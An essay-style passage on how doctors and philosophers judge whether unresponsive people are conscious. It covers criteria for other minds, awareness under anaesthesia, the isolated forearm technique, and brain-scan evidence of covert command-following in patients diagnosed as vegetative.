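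The followers disagree about how strongly this justifies a claim about someone's experience. Crispin Wright holds that criteria entitle a person to a claim unless she knows of something that defeats it. If Tom clutches his leg and groans, and she has no reason to think he is acting, she can reasonably say that he is in pain, even though later evidence may prove her wrong. John McDowell thinks this concedes too much to the sceptic. On his view, if Tom was acting, the criterion only seemed to be satisfied. Charles Chihara and Jerry Fodor (1965) objected to the whole approach. They agreed that children learn about pain and its expression together, but thought that children acquire a way of explaining behaviour, and that its success as an explanation justifies its use.

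Among healthy adults, the appeal to criteria makes doubting all other minds seem pointless. Someone who says that nobody else has ever been in pain, while granting that other people scream when they burn themselves, seems to have stopped using the word "pain" as others do. But these criteria developed among people who can move. A relaxed face and a quiet body normally justify saying that a man is comfortable, but in Smith's case the claim would have been false. On Wright's account, the curare defeats the claim. An observer who didn't know about the drug would still be reasonable in making it, while one who did know would have no criterion for saying whether he was comfortable or not.

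For other creatures, Wittgenstein relied on their resemblance to humans. He wrote in the *Philosophical Investigations* that we can say only of a living human being, or of what behaves like one, that it has sensations, and that the idea of pain already seems to get a foothold with a wriggling fly. This may describe how people use words like "pain", but it does not help with a creature whose behaviour resembles ours in only some respects, because no settled usage covers such a creature.

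### Seeing that someone is in pain

Some philosophers deny that Mary needs to infer anything. They think that when John burns his hand, she sees that he is hurt, without first noting the shape of his mouth and forming a hypothesis. Nathalie Duddington argued in 1919 that people know other minds as directly as they know physical things, and Max Scheler wrote at about the same time that we are directly acquainted with another person's joy in his laughter. In McDowell's modern version, behaviour that really expresses a feeling makes that feeling available to anyone who sees it.

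McDowell's view describes ordinary life fairly, and it rejects the idea that behaviour hides the mind. We can still be mistaken, as in all perception. He accepts that real and feigned pain can look the same to an observer, but he denies that she therefore sees only outward behaviour when the pain is real.

Fred Dretske thinks we cannot see another person's anger, but we can see that the person is angry, much as we can see that a metal rod is hot without seeing the heat. This counts as knowledge only if, in the circumstances, the person would not look angry to us unless they were. Someone who knows the person well, such as a spouse, may meet this condition where a stranger does not.

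A patient under a muscle relaxant would look just as peaceful if she were in agony, so nobody can tell by looking at her that she is comfortable. Animals' faces can mislead us in a similar way. A dolphin appears to smile because of the shape of its jaw, and it would still appear to smile if it were ill. People who have spent years with a species may learn more reliable signs, but they need some other evidence of how the animal feels to find out which signs those are.

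Dretske also thought that we cannot see that another person has a mind. When Mary sees that John is angry, she presupposes that he has one. With healthy adults, there is ordinarily no reason to question this presupposition. But a doctor who wonders whether a woman with a severe brain injury has any experience cannot presuppose the answer.

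## Loss of response and loss of consciousness under anaesthesia

Doctors rarely have time to determine whether a patient has experience, so they ask her to do something and see whether she does it. Hospitals around the world assess head injuries with the Glasgow Coma Scale, which Graham Teasdale and Bryan Jennett published in 1974. The examiner scores how the patient opens her eyes, speaks and moves. For movement, she gets six points if she obeys a request, five if she only reaches towards a painful pinch, and one if she does not move at all. The total ranges from 3 to 15, and by convention a patient who scores 8 or less is in a coma.

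Intensive care nurses use similar scales when they adjust a patient's sedatives. On the Richmond Agitation-Sedation Scale, a calm and alert patient scores 0. A patient who stirs in response to a voice but makes no eye contact scores −3, one who stirs only when shaken scores −4, and one who responds to neither scores −5.

*Consciousness and Anesthesia* (Alkire, Hudetz and Tononi, 2008) traces the habit of equating lost response with lost consciousness in anaesthesia back more than 160 years, to the beginnings of the specialty. Researchers often equate the two as well. *Machine learning for a combined electroencephalographic anesthesia index to detect awareness* used data from 40 surgical patients whom an investigator had asked every thirty seconds to squeeze a hand. When a patient stopped squeezing, the team recorded "loss of consciousness". They had observed a loss of response, so an algorithm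 trained on these labels can at best predict whether a patient will squeeze when asked.

For many purposes, judging consciousness by response does no harm. A nurse can check every hour, without equipment, whether a patient obeys commands. If a patient with a head injury obeyed at noon and doesn't at one o'clock, she may be bleeding inside the skull and need a surgeon, whether or not she is conscious. A patient who no longer answers to her name may soon be unable to keep her airway open. Researchers can also compare drugs by finding the dose at which half of a group stops obeying commands. Even for intensive care units that record brain activity, *Ketamine Across the Dose–State Continuum* favours a clinical scale, supplemented by the raw recording, over a single number from a monitor.

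### Between the command and the squeeze

Suppose an anaesthetist says "squeeze my hand" and the patient does not respond. To respond, the patient would have to hear the words, understand them, remember them for a second or two, be willing to comply, and have working nerves and muscles. A failure in any one of these would prevent the response.

Deafness, paralysis or not knowing the language can keep a conscious patient from responding, but so can less obvious causes. Alkire and colleagues add that some anaesthetics block working memory at doses close to those that abolish consciousness, so a patient may understand the request and immediately forget it. Ketamine can take away the motivation to follow commands. Some patients with damage around the anterior cingulate cortex, a region involved in starting actions, lie with their eyes open and understand questions but may not answer.

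*Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization*, a 2026 review, also concludes from a similar list of steps that a lack of response does not show which step failed. The anaesthetist can rule out some explanations by applying an electric pulse to a nerve in the wrist to see whether the hand muscles still work, or by having an interpreter repeat the request. But no such check can show whether a patient with working muscles and good hearing has no experience, has forgotten the instruction or doesn't care to follow it.

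The choice of task also affects who counts as unresponsive, because a drowsy volunteer might manage a simple task but give up on a harder one. Valli, Radek and colleagues (2023), in *Subjective experiences during dexmedetomidine- or propofol-induced unresponsiveness and non-rapid eye movement sleep*, played their volunteers ten sentences and asked them to squeeze a handle in one hand if the last word made sense and in the other if it didn't. Kantonen, Laaksonen and colleagues (2023), in *Decreased Thalamic Activity Is a Correlate for Disconnectedness during Anesthesia*, asked theirs only to press the handles twice.

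### Consciousness, connectedness and responsiveness

In 2012 Robert Sanders, Giulio Tononi, Steven Laureys and Jamie Sleigh argued that anaesthetists should distinguish between consciousness, connectedness to the surroundings, and responsiveness. Luppi and colleagues later adopted these distinctions for patients with brain injuries, in whom clinicians still use lack of response as the criterion for unconsciousness.

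The scheme changes the goal of general anaesthesia, which Sanders and his co-authors took to be preventing the patient from experiencing the operation. An anaesthetist can do this by abolishing consciousness, or by disconnecting the patient from her surroundings so that any experience she has is not of the operating theatre. A patient lying still while a surgeon removes her gallbladder may be dreaming of a beach, in which case she is conscious but the anaesthetic has worked. If she hears the surgeon and feels the knife but cannot move, she lies just as still, but the anaesthetic has failed badly.

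The same paper also suggests how connectedness might outlast responsiveness. In this proposal, light anaesthesia disables circuits deep in the brain that start spontaneous behaviour. The cortex and thalamus go on combining information, which on this view keeps the patient conscious, and noradrenaline signalling keeps her connected to her surroundings. She would do nothing of her own accord but might still act if asked. This is a hypothesis, and its link between combining information and being conscious comes from Tononi's disputed theory.

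Kantonen and colleagues counted a volunteer as connected if he responded to commands or later reported something that had happened around him, and as disconnected otherwise. This rule would wrongly count a man as disconnected if he heard every word but could not respond and then forgot it all.

### A hand that the drug does not reach

The isolated forearm technique removes one possible reason why a patient's hand might not move. The anaesthetist Michael Tunstall introduced it in 1977 to find out whether women were awake during caesarean sections under general anaesthetic.

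1. The anaesthetist gives the drugs that are supposed to make the patient unconscious.
2. She inflates a cuff around one upper arm until it presses harder than the patient's blood pressure, so that no blood flows into the forearm.
3. She injects the muscle relaxant, which paralyses the rest of the body.
4. She asks the patient to squeeze her hand.
5. If the patient squeezes, she can ask a further question, such as whether the patient is in pain, and agree on a second squeeze as the answer.

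Pandit (2025) explains in *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness* that the anaesthetist can release the cuff during the operation, once the body has taken up or cleared the relaxant. She can then stimulate a nerve in each arm to check that one hand can still move and the other can't. Tunstall once kept a patient largely awake and "conversed" with her throughout her operation using this technique. Pandit thinks nobody would now consider this ethical.

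Sanders and his co-authors reviewed the studies in 2012 and found that a median of 37% of patients had responded. *Isolated forearm technique* (Linassi, Zanatta and colleagues, 2018) pooled 22 studies of adults, in which 393 of 1,131 patients (34.8%) responded at some point between the start of the anaesthetic and the end of surgery.

Studies of ordinary practice have found much lower rates. Sanders, Gaskell, Raz and colleagues (2017), in *Incidence of Connected Consciousness after Tracheal Intubation*, tested 260 patients in several countries shortly after the anaesthetist had inserted a breathing tube, and 12 (4.6%) responded. Because those who responded tended to be young, Richard Lennertz and colleagues then did the same with 338 patients aged 18 to 40. In that study 37 patients (11%) responded, with rates of 13% among women and 6% among men.

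The real gap is even wider, because Linassi and colleagues included the 260 patients from 2017 in their total. Without them, 381 of 871 patients (44%) responded. Several things probably explain the difference. Eight of the 22 studies were of caesareans, for which anaesthetists traditionally gave small doses to protect the baby, and 202 of the 385 women in them responded. Linassi and colleagues classed 16 of the 34 drug combinations as light anaesthesia, and patients tended to respond more often under these, though the difference was not statistically significant. One team got responses from 23 of 32 patients using a combination it described as "general amnesia" rather than general anaesthesia.

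Some of the older studies also kept asking throughout the operation, which gave patients more chances to respond. The two recent cohorts tested patients only in the minutes after the tube went in, so their rates of 4.6% and 11% don't cover a whole operation. That is a likely moment for a response, because the tube is a strong stimulus and the first dose of anaesthetic may be wearing off. Lennertz and colleagues found fewer responses among patients who had received anaesthetic continuously before the tube went in.

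None of 68 patients responded in one of the pooled studies and all 12 did in another, so the average does not describe any particular hospital. Linassi and colleagues considered most of the studies to be of low quality. The technique can also miss patients who hear the request but whose arm is too weak to squeeze. The best estimate for routine practice therefore comes from the recent cohorts, in which around one patient in ten or twenty responded at the moment of testing, with a higher rate among the young.

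### Responding and then remembering nothing

Hardly any of these patients would have appeared in a hospital's statistics on awareness. *Anaesthetic interventions for prevention of awareness during surgery* (2016), a Cochrane review of trials, explains the usual terms. "Awareness" means that the patient later remembers something from the operation, and "wakefulness" means that the patient was conscious during it but remembers nothing. A hospital could therefore have almost no cases of awareness even if many of its patients were conscious during surgery.

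Researchers questioned 253 of the 260 patients in the 2017 cohort after surgery, and none remembered anything from the operation. None of the young adults whom Lennertz and colleagues tested remembered the commands either. Recall was more common in the pooled studies, at 30 of 485 patients (6.2%), but this figure may be too high. Five of the 30 come from a trial in which nobody responded during surgery and whose title begins "Absence of memory", so the table may contain an error.

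Recall is even rarer in large surveys. The United Kingdom's fifth National Audit Project, which Pandit describes as the largest study of accidental awareness, found a rate of about 1 in 8,000 operations with muscle relaxants and 1 in 136,000 without. In *Inhalation of volatile anesthetics via a laryngeal mask*, hospital staff visited nearly all patients within a day of their operation. Of 61,436 patients, 19 said they had been aware, and a committee accepted 16 of these accounts, or about 1 in 3,800 patients. One 31-year-old woman had heard people talking for a few seconds and tried to bite the tube in her throat.

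How many patients report awareness depends partly on how researchers ask. *Detection method of intraoperative awareness* cites an earlier comparison in which the rate was 0.1% with a structured interview about what patients remembered and 0.02% with routine questions about quality of care. In the paper's own trial, researchers using the interview detected awareness in 0.6% of patients soon after surgery and 0.4% a day later, but they detected none when they asked about satisfaction with the anaesthetic.

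Even at 0.6%, recall is several times rarer than response in the isolated forearm studies, so better questions would not account for the difference. The comparison is most convincing within a single cohort, where the same people squeezed a hand and later remembered nothing. This is expected, because anaesthetics impair memory at doses well below those that stop people responding. Alkire and colleagues conclude that a patient's later denial of having been conscious "is no proof of unconsciousness".

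### What unresponsive volunteers report

The isolated forearm technique can detect consciousness only in patients who are connected enough to their surroundings to hear a command. A patient absorbed in a dream would not move her hand. Researchers have to wake patients and ask them about their experiences to detect such dreams.

Valli and colleagues gave 39 healthy men one of two sedatives, dexmedetomidine or propofol, in rising doses until they no longer responded. While still giving the drug, the researchers called each man's name and nudged his shoulder. If he responded, they asked whether he had been dreaming, scanned his brain for several minutes and then interviewed him in full. They then left him undisturbed to see whether he would become unresponsive again. Finally, they raised the dose by 50%, stopped the drug and interviewed him once he had recovered.

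The men became unresponsive 87 times, and the team obtained 76 interviews. In the first round the team roused 29 of the 39 men. In 53 interviews (70%) the man described an experience from the unresponsive period. In seven he felt sure he had experienced something but could not say what, and in 16 he said he had experienced nothing.

Some of these experiences are better evidence than others. Of the 53 reports, 33 included dreams and 47 included things from the laboratory, often mixed with the dreams. One man dreamed that his girlfriend was sitting beside him on the scanner bed while they discussed their holiday plans. Only three reports included a real event that happened while the man was unresponsive and that he could not have expected.

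Reports of experiences involving the laboratory are the weakest evidence, because the men had seen and heard the laboratory before the drug took effect. In 15 cases, a man said "no" when the researchers first asked about dreams but described such experiences after the scan. He may not have thought of them as a dream, or he may have had them during the scan, when he was responsive. If only dreams count, the share of interviews that included an experience falls from 70% to 43%. Some of the dreams may also have occurred while the men were waking up, especially in the last round, where the full interview took place a median of 15 minutes after the infusion ended for propofol and 32 minutes for dexmedetomidine. This is less of a concern in the first round, where 22 of 29 interviews included an experience.

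Kantonen and colleagues used a single dose of each drug, chosen so that about half the men would stop responding, and they added the anaesthetic gas sevoflurane. The table shows the results for the volunteers who became unresponsive.

| Drug | Unresponsive volunteers | Interviewed | Reported dream-like experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dexmedetomidine | 20 | 18 | 15 |
| Propofol | 15 | 11 | 4 |
| Sevoflurane | 30 | 11 | 5 |

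The team could not interview anyone who had become unresponsive on a fourth drug, S-ketamine. On sevoflurane, 19 of the 30 men had no interview, so the rate of dream-like experiences could be anywhere from 17% (5 of 30), if none of those 19 had one, to 80% (24 of 30), if all of them did. The same calculation for dexmedetomidine gives 75% to 85%, so it is fairly safe to conclude that most of the men on that drug who did not press the handles were having experiences.

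*Foundations of Human Consciousness* (2021), an earlier paper on the men whom Valli and colleagues studied, concluded that unresponsiveness "rarely denoted unconsciousness". The interviews support a slightly weaker claim. The men reported an experience in most interviews but none in about a fifth, and nobody knows in how many of those cases the man had an experience and forgot it. Valli and colleagues write that a report of no experience shows only amnesia.

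These doses correspond to mild or moderate sedation, and surgical anaesthesia goes deeper. In earlier studies that Valli and colleagues cite, between 22% and 28% of surgical patients remembered a dream when interviewed immediately after they came round. *Ketamine Across the Dose–State Continuum* describes an experiment in which everyone given ketamine reported long, vivid dreams and nobody given propofol or xenon did. So the sedation studies show that people can go on having experiences after they stop responding, but they don't show how often this happens during surgery.

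### Can a squeeze happen without experience?

In the isolated forearm studies, a patient who squeezes on command must have processed the command, but perhaps without being conscious in the ordinary way. Pandit has argued for years that these patients are neither awake nor fully anaesthetised. He calls their condition "dysanaesthesia" and thinks they may be impaired enough for surgery to go ahead.

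His main evidence is that patients in these studies mostly lie still until somebody speaks to them, and then move their fingers. Someone who woke during surgery with one hand free would surely wave it without being prompted. In about 11% of cases observers saw random jerks, which did not always coincide with anything the surgeon did.

Pandit also compares them with patients who receive no muscle relaxant. These patients do move when surgery stimulates them, but he knows of no report of one moving on command. In one of his studies, 100 urology patients heard a command every two minutes until they woke. Twenty-four moved during the operation, but none moved on command. A second study brought the total to 300 patients, none of whom responded to commands.

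He explains both patterns by what paralysis does to the brain. When the brain sends an order to move, it keeps a copy and compares it with the sensations that come back from the body. If the limb hasn't moved as intended, the mismatch rouses the cortex. A patient with one free arm is paralysed almost everywhere else, so on this account her cortex is more aroused than that of a patient who isn't paralysed, and she can understand a command that the other patient cannot. Luppi and colleagues mention a simpler possibility, that pain from the cuff helps to rouse her.

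If Pandit is right, the technique partly creates the state it detects, and its results do not apply to patients who receive no relaxant. But most of the worry is about patients who do receive one. They have no free arm, and on his account full paralysis is even more arousing. His explanation therefore gives them less reason for comfort, and it does not address whether an aroused cortex comes with experience. Rainer Guillery, the anatomist from whom he takes the idea, thought that consciousness came from this kind of mismatch.

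Pandit admits that the theory came after the facts and makes no testable prediction. He also grants that patients in these studies knew beforehand that someone might ask them to move a hand, which could explain some of the difference. It could also explain why they wait, since a patient who expects an instruction may lie still until it comes, particularly if painkillers have dulled the pain and the anaesthetic has taken away her initiative. Sanders and his co-authors propose that light anaesthesia disables spontaneous behaviour first, which would also keep a fully conscious patient still. Lying still until asked is therefore poor evidence that a patient is not experiencing anything.

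The content of the responses is more informative. Five of the 12 responders in the 2017 cohort squeezed a second time to signal pain. Half of the responders in the study by Lennertz and colleagues did the same, according to the University of Sydney's *During general anaesthesia, 1 in 10 people may be 'conscious' following intubation* (2022). To answer a question about pain truthfully, a patient has to understand it, consider how she feels and choose a reply, and a reflex involves none of these steps.

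Some of the 37 responses, however, may have been twitches. Lennertz and colleagues also read their patients a nonsense statement. Thirteen patients moved after the command but not after the nonsense, and four did the reverse. The difference is just large enough to suggest that the patients as a group understood what they heard, but too small to show this for each of them.

Experience is the more likely explanation for the responses of patients who clearly did understand. Pandit could say that they had access to the information without experience, like Block's imaginary patient with superblindsight, and a squeeze doesn't rule this out. But some patients in the pooled studies later remembered their operations. In one trial, 37 of 56 patients responded, and nine of the 56 had some recall afterwards. If a patient who squeezed her hand can later describe what it was like, she was having an experience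 at the time. It would be strange if others who squeezed in the same way, and differed only in forgetting, had felt nothing. The argument is not conclusive, because those who forgot may have been more deeply anaesthetised.

Dysanaesthesia might also be a kind of experience. A patient could feel the surgeon pulling at her but be too detached to mind, as people on strong painkillers sometimes say they still feel pain but it no longer bothers them. Pandit's more recent article is compatible with this, since he declines to say whether the movements are voluntary or a sign of consciousness.

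He trusts the technique more when the patient does nothing. He writes that if someone undergoing surgery neither moves spontaneously nor responds to repeated commands, the anaesthetist can be sure that she is adequately anaesthetised. This is reasonable if "adequately" means that she is probably not experiencing the operation, and if she has enough strength in her arm to squeeze. But she may still be experiencing something, since most of the men on dexmedetomidine who stopped pressing the handles were dreaming.

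## Unresponsive patients who follow commands in their brain activity

An anaesthetist can check whether a paralysed patient hears her by keeping the muscle relaxant out of one arm, so that the patient can still move it. Neurologists can't do this when a brain injury prevents movement. For decades, they could only ask a patient with open eyes to move a finger or look up, and observe no response. Since 2006, they have also been able to ask the patient to perform a mental task and look for signs of it in her brain activity.

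### How "no response" became "unaware"

The neurosurgeon Bryan Jennett and the neurologist Fred Plum named the vegetative state in 1972, but doctors had described such patients long before. An 1899 report describes a 15-year-old tightrope walker who fell, woke "strangely awake" from a two-week coma, and died after eight months of tube feeding. In *The Vegetative State*, Jennett explains that he and Plum wanted a name that did not presume any particular brain damage, because the damage varied between patients and doctors could seldom be sure of it at the bedside. They chose a term that described behaviour because "the essence of the definition is observed behaviour". A patient was vegetative if she never made a consistently understandable response, by word or gesture, to the people around her.

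The word they chose, "vegetative", suggests more than that. Jennett quotes the Oxford English Dictionary, which describes a vegetative body as one that can grow but is "devoid of sensation and thought". No one at the bedside had observed this absence of experience.

In 1994 a task force of five American medical societies set out seven criteria for diagnosing the vegetative state. *Does any aspect of mind survive brain damage* (Panksepp, Fuchs and colleagues, 2007) reprints them. Three require that the patient show no evidence of awareness of self or environment, of purposeful responses to sights, sounds, touch or pain, or of understanding or using language. The other four are cycles of sleeping and waking, enough brainstem function to survive with nursing care, incontinence, and some preserved reflexes. A doctor can check all seven without knowing whether the patient feels anything. Yet the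 task force's statement, *Medical aspects of the persistent vegetative state* (1994), described the condition as one of "complete unawareness of the self and the environment". *Can she hear me?* (Hawkins, 2026) notes that the statement also called these patients "unaware and insensate".

In *The 1994 Multi-Society Task Force consensus statement on the persistent vegetative state*, Howsepian found that a single paragraph of the Task Force's statement moves from patients "without detectable awareness" to "prolonged unconsciousness". He also objected to its definition of unconsciousness as an inability to experience the environment, because it would count some dreamers as unconscious.

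The task force also argued that these patients lack the "cerebral cortical capacity to be conscious of pain", which is a claim about their brains. But doctors identify vegetative patients by their behaviour, and Jennett had chosen a behavioural term because the brain damage varies so much between patients. Even if nobody can feel pain without a working cortex, a patient's failure to respond does not show that her cortex has stopped working.

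Neurologists do not always take "unaware" to mean "without experience". In a German survey, *Diagnostic and ethical challenges in disorders of consciousness and locked-in syndrome*, 132 neurologists assessed a vegetative patient from a description. Only 9% thought he was aware of himself, but 77% thought he felt pain. Some may have meant only that his body reacts to injury, and others may have thought that awareness requires more than feeling.

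In *Unresponsive wakefulness syndrome* (2010), a European group, Laureys, Celesia and colleagues, proposed that name to replace "vegetative state". They complained that "vegetative" invited comparisons with vegetables, and that around 40% of such diagnoses were wrong. They mention Julia Tavalaro, who later wrote her memoirs. People at her care centre called her "the vegetable" for more than six years although she was conscious. The group considered "unaware" misleading and chose "unresponsive" because doctors can observe unresponsiveness.

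Neurologists had by then defined a separate minimally conscious state, in which patients show some signs of awareness but cannot communicate reliably. Patients who follow commands or say intelligible words are called "minimally conscious plus". Those who do neither, but might follow a moving object with their eyes, are called "minimally conscious minus".

### Imagining tennis

The neuroscientist Adrian Owen began by testing whether vegetative patients could understand speech. According to Scientific American's *Do Brain Scans of Comatose Patients Reveal a Conscious State?*, he played them sentences containing words with two meanings, such as "The dates and pears are in the bowl". Healthy brains work harder to process these sentences, which functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) detects by tracking changes in blood flow and oxygen. A 30-year-old stroke patient showed the same pattern.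 When Owen told other doctors that the man was perceiving speech, they still asked whether he was conscious.

A brain might analyse a sentence automatically, so Owen's team asked for something that a patient would have to decide to do. Scientific American's *Is Anybody in There?* describes their 2006 study of a woman, aged 23, who had spent five months in a vegetative state. When they asked her to imagine playing tennis at Wimbledon, activity rose in her supplementary motor area, a region involved in preparing movements. When they asked her to imagine walking through her home, activity rose in regions that people use to find their way around. Healthy volunteers who did the same tasks had similar scans.

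In a later, larger study at hospitals in Cambridge and Liège, *Willful modulation of brain activity in disorders of consciousness* (2010), Martin Monti and his co-workers tested 54 patients. Five could produce the right brain activity when asked. Of these, two were diagnosed as vegetative and three as minimally conscious.

One man had given no intelligible response in the five years since a traffic accident. Discover's *Scans unlock hidden life in vegetative brains* describes how a team asked him simple questions, such as whether he had a brother, and told him to imagine walking round his house for "yes" and playing tennis for "no". He answered correctly. This is more impressive than imagining tennis when someone mentions it, because the instructions named both activities, so hearing them cannot explain why his brain activity matched the correct answer.

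Doctors might have been able to detect awareness in some of these patients without a scanner. Hawkins points out that one patient diagnosed as vegetative who followed commands in the scanner also showed signs of awareness when doctors did a more thorough bedside examination.

### One in four

The largest study so far, *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024), combined results that six centres had collected between 2006 and 2023. It covered 353 adults who had undergone fMRI, electroencephalography (EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp), or both. The centres gave patients commands such as to imagine playing tennis or to open and close a hand. Of the 241 patients who had followed no commands at the bedside, 60 (25%) showed brain activity consistent with following commands on at least one test.

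Of the 241 patients, 140 were in a coma or vegetative state, and 28 of these (20%) were positive. The other 101 were minimally conscious minus, so doctors already believed that they had some awareness, and 32 of them were positive. People sometimes cite the combined result as a quarter of vegetative patients, which is slightly too high.

The result depended heavily on how many tests a patient had. The centres found a response in 18% of the unresponsive patients who had only fMRI, 13% of those who had only EEG, and 46% of those who had both. A second test gives a patient another opportunity to show a response, but it also makes a positive result by chance more likely. The two methods hardly agreed about who was responding, scoring between 0.02 and 0.04 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Alertness fluctuates after a brain injury, which could explain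 part of the disagreement. The share of positive patients also ranged from 2% at one centre to 45% at another, partly because the centres recruited different patients and used different tasks. The overall figure of 25% is therefore a fair summary of that sample but a poor estimate of how likely another patient is to respond.

### Positive results when nobody gave a command

Positive results come from statistical analyses, which typically compare brain activity after a command with activity at rest and count the patient as positive if the difference is large enough. Michael Young and his co-authors proposed testing these analyses with a "ghost response check", which means running them on recordings from people who were given no commands. Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues (2026) did this in *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following on Electroencephalograms*.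 They took ordinary hospital EEGs, applied the timetable of an imaginary test to each one, and ran ten published analyses, which they had reprogrammed from the papers and public code. Every positive result had to be false, because there were no commands to follow.

Seven of the analyses gave positive results for between 0% and 6.9% of the patients, but the other three gave positive results for 23.3%, 22.2% and 13.8%. The team then fixed its methods and repeated the exercise on 730 new patients, with similar results. Among patients who were comatose a day after a cardiac arrest, the three analyses gave positive results for between 11.5% and 27.3%.

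The analysis that reached 23.3%, first published by Andrew Goldfine and his co-workers in 2011, treats several measurements of the brain's rhythms after each command as independent. Measurements taken close together tend to resemble each other, so this overcounts the evidence. Gorenshtein and colleagues corrected the error by treating each command as a single unit. With the correction, only 6 of 722 new patients (0.8%) tested positive. The corrected analysis could still detect a genuine response, since it was positive in 93.4% of sessions in which stroke patients alternated between imagining movements and resting.

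The other two analyses had different faults. One searches through many settings and moments for the best result, which makes a good result by chance more likely. Its inventors used it to choose patients for training with a brain–computer interface, where false positives matter less than in a diagnosis. The other has a threshold that chance alone would reach about 12% of the time. When Gorenshtein and colleagues allowed seven attempts per patient, the share of patients with at least one positive result rose from 14% to 63%.

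These figures do not show that the patients in the original studies were false positives. The published descriptions leave many choices open, and a second program written from the same descriptions gave very different results from the first for two of the analyses. A recording without commands also differs from a recording of someone who hears commands but doesn't follow them. Hearing a voice may change a person's EEG even if they understand nothing, so the true rate of false positives could be higher or lower.

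The study weakens confidence in the 25% figure because some of Bodien and colleagues' centres analysed EEGs by comparing the strength of brain rhythms, the same general approach as the 2011 analysis. Nobody knows how many of the 60 positive patients would remain positive under a corrected analysis. At least 11 would, because they were tested only with fMRI, which Gorenshtein and colleagues did not examine.

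### How many positive patients are really following commands

How much a false-positive rate matters depends on how many patients can follow commands. Suppose a hospital tests 1,000 unresponsive patients, 150 of whom follow commands in their heads, and the test detects 120 of them. The other 850 do not follow commands, but some test positive by mistake. The table compares the results at the two false-positive rates found for the 2011 analysis, before and after correction.

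| | False-positive rate of 23% | False-positive rate of 0.8% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who follow commands and test positive | 120 | 120 |
| Patients who do not follow commands but test positive | 196 | 7 |
| All positive results | 316 | 127 |
| Share of positive results that are genuine | 38% | 94% |
| Patients who follow commands but test negative | 30 | 30 |

At the higher rate, a family told that the test was positive should still think their relative probably wasn't following the commands, whereas at the lower rate they can be fairly confident that she was. Both tests detect the same 120 people, so researchers could not distinguish them by measuring only how well each detects people who follow commands.

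Even the better test's positive results would be less reliable where covert command-following is rare, as it may be in deep coma. If only 20 patients in 1,000 followed commands and the test detected 16 of them, it would also produce about 8 false positives, so about a third of its positive results would be wrong.

A false positive here means that the test indicates the patient followed the command when she did not. She may still be conscious. If she is, a doctor who relies on the result and tells her family that she is conscious will be right, even though the result was wrong.

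### Patients whom the tests miss

The invented test detects 80% of those who follow commands, which is probably too high. Bodien and colleagues also tested 112 patients who could follow commands or speak intelligibly at the bedside, and fMRI or EEG detected a response in only 43 of them (38%). At that rate, a test in the invented hospital would find 57 of the 150 patients and miss 93.

This is partly because the tasks are hard. A patient can squeeze a hand by understanding one request and acting on it once, but to produce a clear signal in a scanner she has to keep returning to an imaginary tennis match for minutes, without drifting off and without seeing any result. Even healthy volunteers sometimes fail. The centres detected a response in 70% to 100% of them, in groups of 5 to 16 people. When Gorenshtein and colleagues applied one published analysis to recordings from 47 awake stroke patients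 who had been asked to imagine hand movements, only nine tested positive.

Hawkins describes a 2011 study by Jonathan Bardin and his co-workers in which three people with severe brain injuries showed no sign of following commands in the scanner. One of them later recovered enough to communicate, and she said that she had understood the task and tried to do it. Her memory could be mistaken, but she recalled a particular request and her effort to follow it, and she had little reason to invent this. If she was right, she was conscious during the scan even though it showed no sign that she was following commands.

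Some patients move in response to commands, but too slightly for anyone to notice. For *Computer vision detects covert voluntary facial movements in unresponsive brain injury patients*, Cheng, Swarna and colleagues (2025) filmed the faces of 37 comatose patients while a recording asked them to open their eyes, smile or stick out their tongue. Their software tracked skin movements as small as a fifth of a millimetre and detected eye-opening about four days before the doctors did, on average. Because a voice can wake a patient who doesn't understand the words, the team trained a second program to guess the command from the movement, and 81% of eye-opening responses matched the request to open the eyes. Closer observation may be enough to detect command-following in some patients in whom it seems hidden.

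### Does following a command show experience?

Researchers have used 25 different names for the condition of these patients. In *Consensus on covert awareness* (Schnakers, Overbeek and colleagues, 2025), 75 specialists completed two rounds of voting on the alternatives. "Covert awareness" was favoured by 87%, "covert consciousness" by 66% and "covert cognition" by 34%. The definition they agreed on covers patients with disorders of consciousness who cannot communicate by speech or gesture but may be able to follow commands, or communicate, by changing their own brain activity. This definition does not mention experience, so the name goes beyond it, and a vote cannot justify that. The term "unaware" likewise went too far in 1994, but in the opposite direction.

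Someone who imagines tennis when asked, stops when asked, and then imagines her home has understood the instructions, kept them in mind, and chosen to cooperate. Healthy people are conscious when they do this, and for most of them the imagining is itself an experience. Experience is therefore a good explanation of the patient's scan too, particularly if she can use the same method to answer questions.

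The neurologist Lionel Naccache doubted this explanation when the tennis study appeared. In a question quoted by the British Psychological Society, he asked why the woman never moved on purpose if she was conscious and the pathways that control movement were undamaged. She may have lost the ability to start an action. Jennett describes an adolescent girl with a brain tumour who lay silent and still with her eyes open, apparently attentive, and sometimes whispered a word. Doctors reversed her condition three times by drawing fluid from the tumour, so her muscles had been able to work all along. Naccache's question is still a reason to examine such a patient again, since she may be able to do more than anyone has seen.

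Others suspected that the word "tennis" might by itself trigger activity in the brain's movement areas, much as the word "lemon" can make the mouth water. This is a reasonable worry about a single scan, but it does not explain how the man in the Monti study could answer questions, because he heard the same instructions whichever answer was true.

The neurologist Parashkev Nachev and the philosopher Peter Hacker object that the scans show only cognition. A brain might register an instruction, retain it and respond to it without the patient experiencing anything. Block's imaginary patient with superblindsight shows that this is at least conceivable. Wang, Xue and Di (2026), in *From detection to decision*, partly agree. They hold that a response in the brain is not direct evidence of experience, and that it mainly shows that a lack of behaviour does not establish a lack of consciousness.

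The objection is weakened by the fact that it applies equally to patients who can move. When a woman squeezes a doctor's hand on request, the doctor concludes that she is conscious. The squeeze is evidence that she heard, understood and complied, and so is a genuine response in the scanner. It is hard to see why a signal travelling down the arm should make the difference between experience and none. Someone could reply that a squeeze is no evidence either, but that would mean doubting whether anyone with a severe brain injury is conscious, and perhaps whether anyone else is. Hacker is a leading interpreter of Wittgenstein, and a follower of Wittgenstein might answer that squeezing a hand is part of what we mean by calling someone aware, while a pattern on a scan is not. But people learned to use such words before anyone could answer a question without moving. A man who correctly answers,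 through his brain activity, whether he has a brother is doing something very close to what people have always treated as a sign of awareness.

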